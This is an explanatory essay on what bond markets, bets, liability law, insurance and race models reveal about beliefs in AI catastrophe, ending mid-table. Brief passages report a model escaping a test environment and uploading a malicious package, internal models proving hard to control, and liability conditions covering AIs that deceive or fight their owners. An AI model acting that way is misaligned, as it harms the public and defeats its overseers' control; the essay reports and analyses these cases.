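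A release can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict when the first general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 where it moved earlier.

Interest rates move for many reasons, so the researchers checked how often chance would produce falls this large. One test replaced the true release dates with random dates from the same year, 5,000 times. Another kept the true dates but shifted the whole record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The table shows how likely a result at least as extreme as the real one would be if releases had no effect, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

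| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All, random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All, shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Good news, random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Good news, shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Bad news, random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Bad news, shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

The results for good news are fairly strong in the shorter window and weaker in the longer one. In a third test, yields in the shorter window tended to fall further the more the forecast date moved closer, with a correlation of 0.59 for twenty-year bonds, but there was no clear relationship in the longer window. The main pattern remained when any single release was excluded. This matters because GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which affected bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI.

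Andrews and Farboodi then used a version of the formula to calculate what investors would have to believe. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered investors' expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly probability they assigned to an extreme event by 0.098 points, or some of each. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ but not the probability. The extreme event could be extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money, since an extra dollar is useless either way.

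If all 30 releases had the average effect, the yearly chance of an extreme event would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it would have been at least 2.93 percent before ChatGPT came out, or about 59 percent over thirty years. Investors would then have spent three years of rapid progress in AI becoming convinced that it would change very little. This is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi also find their figures surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

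There is also direct evidence that beliefs about extinction can't fully explain the bond price movements around the releases. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds are both worthless if everyone is dead, so a change in the probability of extinction should move both prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. For long-term bonds, the ratio did change, so investors must have revised some other belief too, possibly about inflation.

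Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reported an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and answered the question in the title with "No". In the revised paper, Andrews and Farboodi come closer to yes. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases seem to move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. They do not claim to know in which direction investors expect AI to change the economy.

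### How good news about AI could lower yields

The pattern may depend on which models researchers count. Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that the company keeps the model on its own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to make a sample of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero.

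Open and closed models use similar technology, so it would be odd if one kind made extinction more likely and the other less likely. Investors may instead be reacting to who will profit. A closed model could concentrate the gains in a few firms, whereas an open one might lead thousands of firms to borrow money for their own computers. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back, which conflicts with the most striking result in the other study. Andrews and Farboodi, however, report that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models. Because there have been so few releases, the disagreement may last for some time.

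Even if yields fall on good news, investors may not be expecting slower growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero (Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*). Unlike the simple formula, the model includes more than one kind of person.

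Imagine an economy with one owner and one worker, who each consume 50 units a year. AI doubles the total to 200, but the owner gets 170 and the worker gets 30. A worker who expects this will want to save beforehand, despite the coming boom. If workers mostly buy safe bonds while owners invest in AI companies, the workers' saving will push down the interest rate on bonds.

Maresca had earlier published a model with the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who are wealthier when the technology arrives control more of the AI labour, and interest rates rise (to 16 percent in one forecast). Blockworks quotes him as saying that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities." If he is right, someone who doesn't know how AI will divide wealth can't tell from theory alone whether a coming boom should raise or lower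 the interest rate on safe bonds.

The finance economist Hanno Lustig and his co-authors Kung and Paron offer a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When the economy grows faster, the American government collects much more tax but spends only a little more. Official rules of thumb imply that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending, on programmes such as pensions, by only $43 billion. Faster growth therefore makes the government's debt safer, and investors will accept a lower yield on it. The three economists calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account.

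On this account, the typical release needs to raise expected growth by only about a hundredth of a percentage point to explain a 9-basis-point fall in yields, which is much easier to believe than the changes in the simple model. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that the price of insurance against an American government default did not change systematically around the releases. Sound public finances also lower the risk of inflation, but that can't easily explain why yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. Kung and Paron and Lustig add that Congress might spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

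Interest rates are no longer low, so they can't be cited as proof that investors dismiss AI. The rise in rates does not prove that investors expect extinction, since deficits and corporate borrowing could explain it, and a fall in yields after an impressive release does not show that investors expect AI to disappoint. But a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years should add almost 7 points to the ten-year real rate, which was below 3 percent in December 2026. This suggests that most of the money in the bond market belongs to people who either do not expect to die soon or do not act on that expectation.

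Even so, an outsider can learn little from this about the true risk. Bond prices usually reflect good information because people who know something can profit from it. An investor who learned that a government would default could bet against its bonds and collect when everybody else found out. Someone who learned that AI would kill everyone could benefit from such a bet only if others found out while there was still time to spend the profit.

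### Should worriers short the market?

Tyler Cowen has asked people who expect a catastrophe whether they are "short the market," and he renewed the challenge in 2026. Going short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later to return it. If the price falls from $100 to $60, the short seller keeps the $40 difference. Cowen argues that people who really foresee disaster should be willing to bet on it. Economists would call such a bet a costly signal of belief, unlike a blog post, which is cheap talk.

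The commentator Matthew Yglesias and others replied that the same beliefs are a reason to buy AI shares. Most people who fear AI think it will become extremely powerful, and a company that owns such a technology may make a lot of money before anything goes wrong.

An investor can think that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and, given the right odds, should still buy shares in an AI company. Suppose a share costs $100 and the investor sees three possible futures. There is a 90 percent chance that AI succeeds and the price rises to $300, a 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone without warning, and a 5 percent chance that other investors foresee the extinction and the price falls to $40 a few years beforehand. A short seller would lose $200 in the first case and gain $60 in the third. In the second, money would be useless, so it counts as zero. The short seller's expected loss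 is therefore $177, and a buyer's expected gain is the same amount. Going short would make sense only if the third case were more than three times as likely as the first.

Selling the shares and keeping the money in a bank doesn't protect anyone from extinction either, since a bank account would be just as worthless afterwards. A person who expects to die can gain by spending more now, but not by moving their savings elsewhere.

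Cowen's challenge works better against someone who expects things to get visibly worse before the catastrophe. A person who is sure that AI will cause a series of ever larger disasters, with plenty of time for markets to react, ought to see a way to profit. But they would also have to guess when prices will fall, and a short seller who bets too early can go bankrupt before that happens.

Share prices are also a poor measure of what investors think about extinction. Chow and colleagues explain that a risk of extinction lowers the value of shares, while faster growth can raise it through higher profits or lower it through higher interest rates, which make future profits worth less today. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting pattern around AI releases in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Shares can also fall because investors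 expect a warning to lead to new laws. Brooks linked the sell-off in November 2026 to worries about stricter regulation and permits for data centres. Someone who shorted AI companies that week would have made money even if nobody had changed their mind about extinction.

The interest-rate argument suggests a different trade, betting that long-term real rates will rise. At the May 2023 rate of 1.6 percent, a promise to pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years was worth about $62. At 3 percent, it is worth about $41. An investor who made this bet because they feared AI would have done well by August 2026. They would have done equally well if the government's deficits had caused the whole rise, so the profit is weak evidence that the fear was justified.

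### Why prediction markets can't price extinction

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a candidate wins an election sells for 30 cents, traders as a group give the candidate roughly a 30 percent chance. This method does not work for estimating the chance of extinction.

Suppose an exchange offers a contract that pays $100 in 2050 if humanity has died out. Nobody would be left to pay or collect, so the contract is worth nothing even to a buyer who thinks extinction is certain. Traders who understood this would keep the price low however likely they thought extinction was.

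The opposite contract, which pays $100 in 2050 if humanity has survived, should cost the same as an ordinary safe bond that pays $100 on the same day, however likely traders think extinction is. The two pay the same in every future where anyone can spend money, so a trader who thinks extinction has a 1 percent chance and one who thinks it has a 50 percent chance should both be willing to swap one for the other. Andrews and Farboodi's comparison of two kinds of government bond uses the same fact.

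Markets can better price smaller disasters that leave courts, banks and most traders intact. Those prices might contain useful information about the dangers that could come before a catastrophe, though someone would still have to estimate how often a smaller disaster leads to a larger one. The only price that depends on the probability of extinction itself is the price of having money now instead of later, which is why economists turned to interest rates. Two people can also bet privately on the end of the world by trading money now for money later.

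### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before 2030. Caplan, who thought the fear unfounded, paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately so that Yudkowsky could use the money before any catastrophe. If AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

To see what the bet implies, suppose Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow or invest money at a real interest rate r. After 13 years the $100 is worth 100(1 + r)¹³ in today's money. He expects to repay $200 with probability 1 − p, where p is his probability of doom by 2030. He breaks even when

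100(1 + r)¹³ = 200(1 − p), so p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |

The bet is attractive to Yudkowsky if his probability of doom is above the break-even figure, and to Caplan if his is below it. At 5 percent real interest, someone who gave doom a 10 percent chance would gladly take Yudkowsky's side. The 2-to-1 terms would show that the pessimist thinks doom is at least 50 percent likely, as people often assume, only if money earned nothing for 13 years.

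The bet is like a loan to Yudkowsky at 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Anyone whose alternative is a more expensive loan, such as a credit card balance, should accept Caplan's $100 even if they are certain that the world will survive. So Yudkowsky's acceptance doesn't reveal how likely he thinks catastrophe is, and with only $100 at stake he may have had other reasons, such as making a point in public. The bet does show that Caplan doubted catastrophe enough to risk a little money.

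Larger bets of this kind would depend on the lender trusting the borrower to repay. Suppose an engineer who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years wants to borrow $100 from a sceptic for that period, and the safe real interest rate is 2.9 percent a year. Without any risk of extinction, the fair repayment would be about $133. Because the engineer sees only a 90 percent chance of having to repay, they should be willing to promise up to $148. If the sceptic were sure of being repaid, the extra $15 would be profit. But if the sceptic sees a 10 percent chance that the engineer will go bankrupt or refuse to pay, they need a promise of $148 just to break even, and so have nothing to gain from the bet.

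## Would companies make AI safe without being required to?

Investors who expect no catastrophe may be assuming that AI companies will prevent one out of self-interest. A company that sells a dangerous product can lose its customers, reputation, investors and insurance, and a large enough catastrophe would kill its owners too. Customers already care about reliability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which some 60 percent of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. A developer whose models failed less often could win that business.

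In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that bad publicity from a lawsuit deters companies more than the damages do. Insurers can also put pressure on companies. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment because they were worried about fires. No law made manufacturers take the tests, but insurers and shops came to expect the laboratory's mark.

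### Failures that customers can see

Market pressure works well against harms that are frequent, visible and easy to trace to one firm. Suppose a shop uses an AI program that gives a wrong answer once in every 1,000 conversations. With 10,000 conversations a month, the shop will see about ten mistakes. It knows who sold it the program, and it can switch to a rival's program that makes only five.

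Suppose a careless developer's models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a global catastrophe, while a careful rival's have a 0.1 percent chance. The careless developer still has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and it can charge less because it spends less on safety. Until a catastrophe happens, both firms have the same safety record, so customers who would pay for the safer model can't tell which one it is.

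Concern for reputation can even make rare dangers worse. Ramakrishnan points out that a company may prefer not to investigate its product's risks, because it could find evidence that would embarrass it and help people sue it.

### Miller's argument

In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, James Miller, an economist who usually defends free markets, argues that AI combines nearly everything that makes an externality hard to fix. He starts with a noisy bakery, whose few neighbours can bargain with the baker or move away. If the bakery instead pollutes the air of a whole city, too many people are affected to bargain, but a city government can measure the pollution and limit it. If the pollution spreads around the world, governments have to agree with each other. If the harm comes decades later, politicians have little reason to act before the next election. With AI, people also disagree about whether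 the harm will come at all, and few politicians understand how it might.

Miller doesn't think individual conscience would be enough to make AI safe. An engineer who refuses to work on dangerous AI will be replaced, so the refusal reduces the risk only to the extent that the replacement is worse at the job. Likewise, a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

One commenter objected that a chief executive, who has far more control than an engineer, should stop if they value their life and expect superintelligence to end it. That is true of an executive who is nearly certain of this, but a smaller risk may not be enough to make them stop. Suppose a delay would cost a company $1 billion and cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. An executive who owns 2 percent of the company would lose $20 million. If they would pay at most $5 million to avoid a one-in-a-thousand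 chance of dying, they won't delay. Yet if each of the world's eight billion people would pay $10 for the same reduction in risk, the delay is worth $80 billion.

Miller assumes that superintelligence would be very dangerous and gives a reason to doubt that markets would remove the danger. His argument is therefore not evidence that the danger exists. He tentatively suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, which competition law normally forbids. He admits that the companies might become too powerful, and another commenter noted that each company would gain by breaking the agreement.

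### The judgment-proof problem

A more common remedy is to make companies pay for the harm they do, but they may not have enough money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Since they can't lose more than they have, they will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000. Economists call such a person or firm judgment-proof.

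Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 1 percent chance of doing $100 trillion of harm, which is a little less than the world economy produces in a year. Removing that risk is worth 1 percent of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion, to society. But the company can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected liability is 1 percent of that, or $10 billion. A $50 billion safety programme that removed the risk would therefore cost the company more than it could expect to save, even though the programme would be worth 20 times its cost to society.

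Even these figures overstate what victims could recover, because a company's market value isn't cash and would probably collapse after such a disaster. If the disaster caused human extinction, there would be nobody left to sue.

Shavell shows that judgment-proof firms have incentives to take on too many dangerous activities and to take too little care. In Ramakrishnan's example of too little care, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns below show the cost of the safety measures plus the expected cost of the disaster, assuming that the developer must always pay as much as it can.

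| Safety measures | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are by far the best for society, but the developer saves money by choosing the basic ones.

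### Strict liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks liability can still do a lot to reduce AI risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he observes that many AI harms, unlike those of greenhouse gases, should be traceable to a particular system and company. Victims generally have to prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and with AI nobody may know of one. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply strict liability to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

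Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is adequate, because a court can find that releasing a dangerous model was itself careless. He also argues that strict liability gives worse incentives to a firm that a disaster would bankrupt. The firm would lose everything even if it had been careful, whereas under negligence law, taking reasonable care could save it.

The table only partly supports his claim. If courts considered the advanced measures reasonable, the developer would choose them, because they would cost $50 million and leave it owing nothing after a disaster, while the basic measures have an expected cost of $60 million. But if courts demanded the comprehensive measures, it would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would still choose the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. Negligence law therefore reduces the gap between what the developer does and what society needs without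 eliminating it.

Strict liability also makes a company pay for all the harm its model causes, although much of the benefit may go to other people. A freely downloadable model might help a thousand firms defend their computers and one criminal attack them. The developer would owe damages for the attack but earn little from helping the firms.

### Damages for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making companies pay some of the damages before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a small accident that could have been much larger, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had imposed on everyone else.

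For example, suppose that flaws of a certain kind cause 1,000 small accidents for every $100 trillion catastrophe. If courts add $100 billion to the damages for each small accident, companies will pay $100 trillion on average for every catastrophe, and a company worth $1 trillion can afford each payment. But if there are only ten small accidents per catastrophe, courts would have to add $10 trillion to the damages for each one, which no company could pay, and if there are no small accidents, companies would never pay these added damages at all.

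In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the method fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to come with warnings. It also requires courts to estimate how often a small accident would have become a catastrophe, and nobody has a tested model for that. American law is another obstacle, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one any less likely.

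### Hanson's formula

Robin Hanson, who doubts that an AI will suddenly take off and escape its owners, proposed a similar scheme in *Foom Liability*. He wanted a policy that would cost little if he was right and help a great deal if he was wrong. The company would owe damages of

D = (M + H)F^N,

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum and F is a number greater than 1. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control or stole property, or its owners monitored it negligently.

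If M and H are both $10 million and F is 3, an accident that meets none of the conditions costs the company $20 million. One that meets four costs $1.62 billion, and one that meets all eight costs about $131 billion. Because M is a fixed sum, even a nearly harmless escape could be expensive.

Yudkowsky said that he could see the scheme helping if it were enforced worldwide. Worldwide enforcement would be hard to achieve, since companies could move to countries with weaker laws. Lawmakers would also have to choose M and F in the formula based on how dangerous they think AI is. The scheme also covers only one kind of catastrophe. If a terrorist used an obedient AI to design a pathogen, the case might meet only two or three of the eight conditions.

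### Compulsory insurance

Both Weil and Hanson would require AI companies to carry insurance. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer, which has its own money at stake, that the next model was safe enough to cover. If the insurer charged the full expected cost of the harm, the developer would also have to count that cost when deciding whether to build the model.

Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its staff, good training won't lower the premium. Without insurance, the utility would at least train them to protect its own $200 million, but full cover removes that reason too. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*,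 adds that such rules can shut out firms with few assets even when their work is worthwhile.

Insurers can check whether an AI company ran a test or secured its model. They would find it much harder to check whether the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, because even developers struggle to tell.

A reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability* and posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the most ambitious AI companies insure themselves against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought Hanson's plan was effectively a near-total ban on developing human-level AI, but came to prefer it to a pause. Whether compulsory insurance would amount to a ban depends on what insurers are willing to sell.

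### What insurers will cover

Insurers currently sell very little cover for AI failures. Trout and colleagues found specialist policies with limits of up to $50 million. The smallest amount in the LessWrong proposal is 200 times that, and a $100 trillion catastrophe would be two million times that. Most of insurers' exposure to AI comes from ordinary policies that never mention AI, and many insurers are trying to get rid of that exposure. Since January 2026, standard American policy wording has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the exclusions that insurers filed, and Lucas (2026) reported in November, in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, that exclusions were spreading to professional policies too.

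Some AI developers do not have enough insurance. OpenAI could not buy as much coverage as it might need for lawsuits, according to a 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by EconoFact, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had also not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

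Insurers have few past losses from which to price AI risks, and the risks are hard to spread, so their retreat doesn't mean that they expect a catastrophe. A thousand insured houses rarely burn down on the same day, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions in cover by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. This may be optimistic, since the lead author works for a company that insures AI. Even that much cover would be far too small for a global catastrophe.

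### The nuclear precedent

Governments have dealt with uninsurable risks before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made private nuclear power possible in the United States by dividing the cost of an accident into layers. Ordinary insurers now cover about the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion. The government is the backstop for costs above that. Because operators share the second layer, each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would require security measures in return for its protection.

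But the first two layers add up to $13.5 billion, or about 0.014 percent of a $100 trillion catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which also takes nuclear power as a model for AI, notes that the act caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Such a cap makes firms judgment-proof by law, because they pay nothing for harm beyond it. Nuclear accidents are also fairly easy to recognise, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what would count as an "AI incident".

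None of these schemes gives companies enough incentive to do safety research. If one company discovers how to align a superintelligence, its rivals can copy the idea, so the company gains only a small part of what the discovery is worth. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for this research.

### What companies did in 2026

The best evidence for the optimists came in April, when Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave early access to organisations that run or write important software, so they could repair it first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

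Anthropic gave up sales to do this. But if criminals had used the model for a wave of break-ins, the harm would have been quick, visible and fairly easy to trace to Anthropic, so self-interest should prevent this kind of danger. The restraint was also short. In June, the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

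Over the summer, companies failed at the much easier task of keeping their models inside a test environment. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The companies made these basic mistakes even though they had strong commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment.

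The break-ins did not seem to bother investors much. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, ahead of its stock market debut on November 19 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It might have raised more without the break-ins.

Five days after the debut, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to control in internal tests. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than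 100 technical employees to safety work (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

No law required any of this, so it supports the optimists' case. But keeping a model from customers mainly prevents misuse. A model that resists control could do so inside the company, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company can also end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. Amodei does not seem to think voluntary care is enough, since in the same essay he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or evaluators they license.

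The failure of Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, is harder to interpret. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Families had sued it over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. The harms were visible and the families traced them to one firm, so market pressure should have been strong.

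In December a buyer bid a little over $32 million for Character.ai's platform, about 3 percent of the firm's earlier value, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). An optimist could say that rivals will be more careful after seeing a company accused of harming children lose nearly everything. However, the lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, and any penalty came after the deaths. If a court awarded the families $50 million, the sale would not raise enough to pay them, even with no other creditors.

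## Does competition between AI companies raise the danger?

A sceptic may conclude that the leaders of AI companies don't believe their own warnings, because they keep building a product that they would presumably stop making if they thought it might kill everyone. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, asks why nobody shuts everything down until we know it is safe, and gives the usual answer, which is that the developers are in an arms race.

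People have built dangerous technologies before despite fearing them. In 1942, some physicists working on the atomic bomb feared that an explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought accepting Nazi rule was better than running that risk. Compton later decided he could accept a risk of up to about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work continued.

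### A race that neither firm wants

Suppose two firms must each decide whether to build a very powerful AI. The numbers here are only illustrative. The prize for building it is worth 100, and doom costs each firm 300, whether or not it took part. If one firm builds alone, the probability of doom is 20 percent. If both race, they take less care and the probability is 25 percent, and each has an even chance of winning the prize if the world survives. A firm can then expect:

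- 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 if it builds alone
- −0.2 × 300 = −60 if it stays out while its rival builds
- 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 300 = −37.5 if both build

| | Rival stays out | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 0 | −60 |
| Firm builds | +20 | −37.5 |

If the rival stays out, the firm does better by building, because it gets 20 instead of 0. If the rival builds, the firm still does better by building, because it loses 37.5 instead of 60. So both build, although both would be better off if neither did, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

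Both firms take the danger into account. Once its rival is building, a firm faces a 20 percent chance of doom even if it stays out of the race. Joining raises that chance to 25 percent, an expected loss of 15, but also gives the firm a share of the prize worth 37.5.

The result depends on the probability of doom and the size of the prize. A second firm would do better to stay out if its entry raised the probability of doom above about 31 percent. If the prize were worth less than 40, a firm would do better not to build even if its rival was building. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

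### More firms, less safety

Real companies also choose how carefully to build. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but slows the firm down. In this model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

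When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. The two firms in the example are at that threshold, because the winner's expected payoff is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 300 = 0. If a third firm joins and the probability of doom rises to 28 percent, even the winner can expect to lose 12. Before anyone knows who will win, each firm expects to lose 60, but a firm that dropped out while the other two kept racing would expect to lose 75. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

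Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it doesn't always make it more dangerous. When there are few firms, winning is still worth something, so a firm with more computing power has a reason to use some of it to protect the prize. Extra resources therefore lower the risk of doom when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. This means a limit on computing power could backfire in an industry with few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain.

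A firm can also make the race safer by committing to a slower pace, if its rivals believe the commitment. They then have less reason to hurry, and everyone may end up better off. A public project could have a similar effect, but only if it stayed cautious, because adding an ordinary competitor makes the race worse.

### What building reveals about belief

In the two-firm example, a firm that stopped alone would lose 22.5, while a rule that stopped both firms would save it 37.5. A firm could therefore sincerely ask for regulation and keep building until the regulation came. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that he replied, "I think so," and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed.

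This answers the sceptic's puzzle, but it doesn't show that the companies are sincere. A firm that saw no danger would also build, and would expect 50 from a race between two firms. A company's decision to build is therefore poor evidence of what its leaders believe.

A company's attitude to a strict rule is better evidence of whether it believes in the danger. If a rule stopped both firms, the firm that sees no danger would lose 50, while the frightened firm would gain 37.5. This test works only if the rule would restrain the company that asks for it. A company might support a weak rule, or one that mainly hurt its rivals, out of self-interest, as in regulatory capture.

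### Stopping together

The firms' incentives change if AI is more dangerous. Suppose the probability of doom is 30 percent if one firm builds alone and 35 percent if two firms race. Building alone now has an expected loss of 20, so a firm will stay out if it is confident that its rival will too. If it expects the rival to build, it will still build, because its expected loss is 72.5 if it races and 90 if it stays out. Neither firm would therefore gain by breaking an agreement to stay out, as long as it trusts the other to keep it.

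Fudenberg and Koh model two competing firms for which the danger comes from advancing the technology and ends once both have stopped for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level, because the firm that stops first knows that its rival will follow. If each finds out only after a long delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger, and racing forever can become an equilibrium. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely never to stop, both always race until disaster strikes.

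Faster monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt a firm to keep going until it sees the other stop, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of a common limit on research. In his main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. The limit would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of the rivalry so that laboratories would race at that speed. A more robust finding is that one laboratory achieves much less by slowing down alone, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

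On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, such an accord can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but it does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains just as much from moving fast.

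### What racers know about each other

A much older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), shows that information can make a race more dangerous. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's success. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

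Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

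| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
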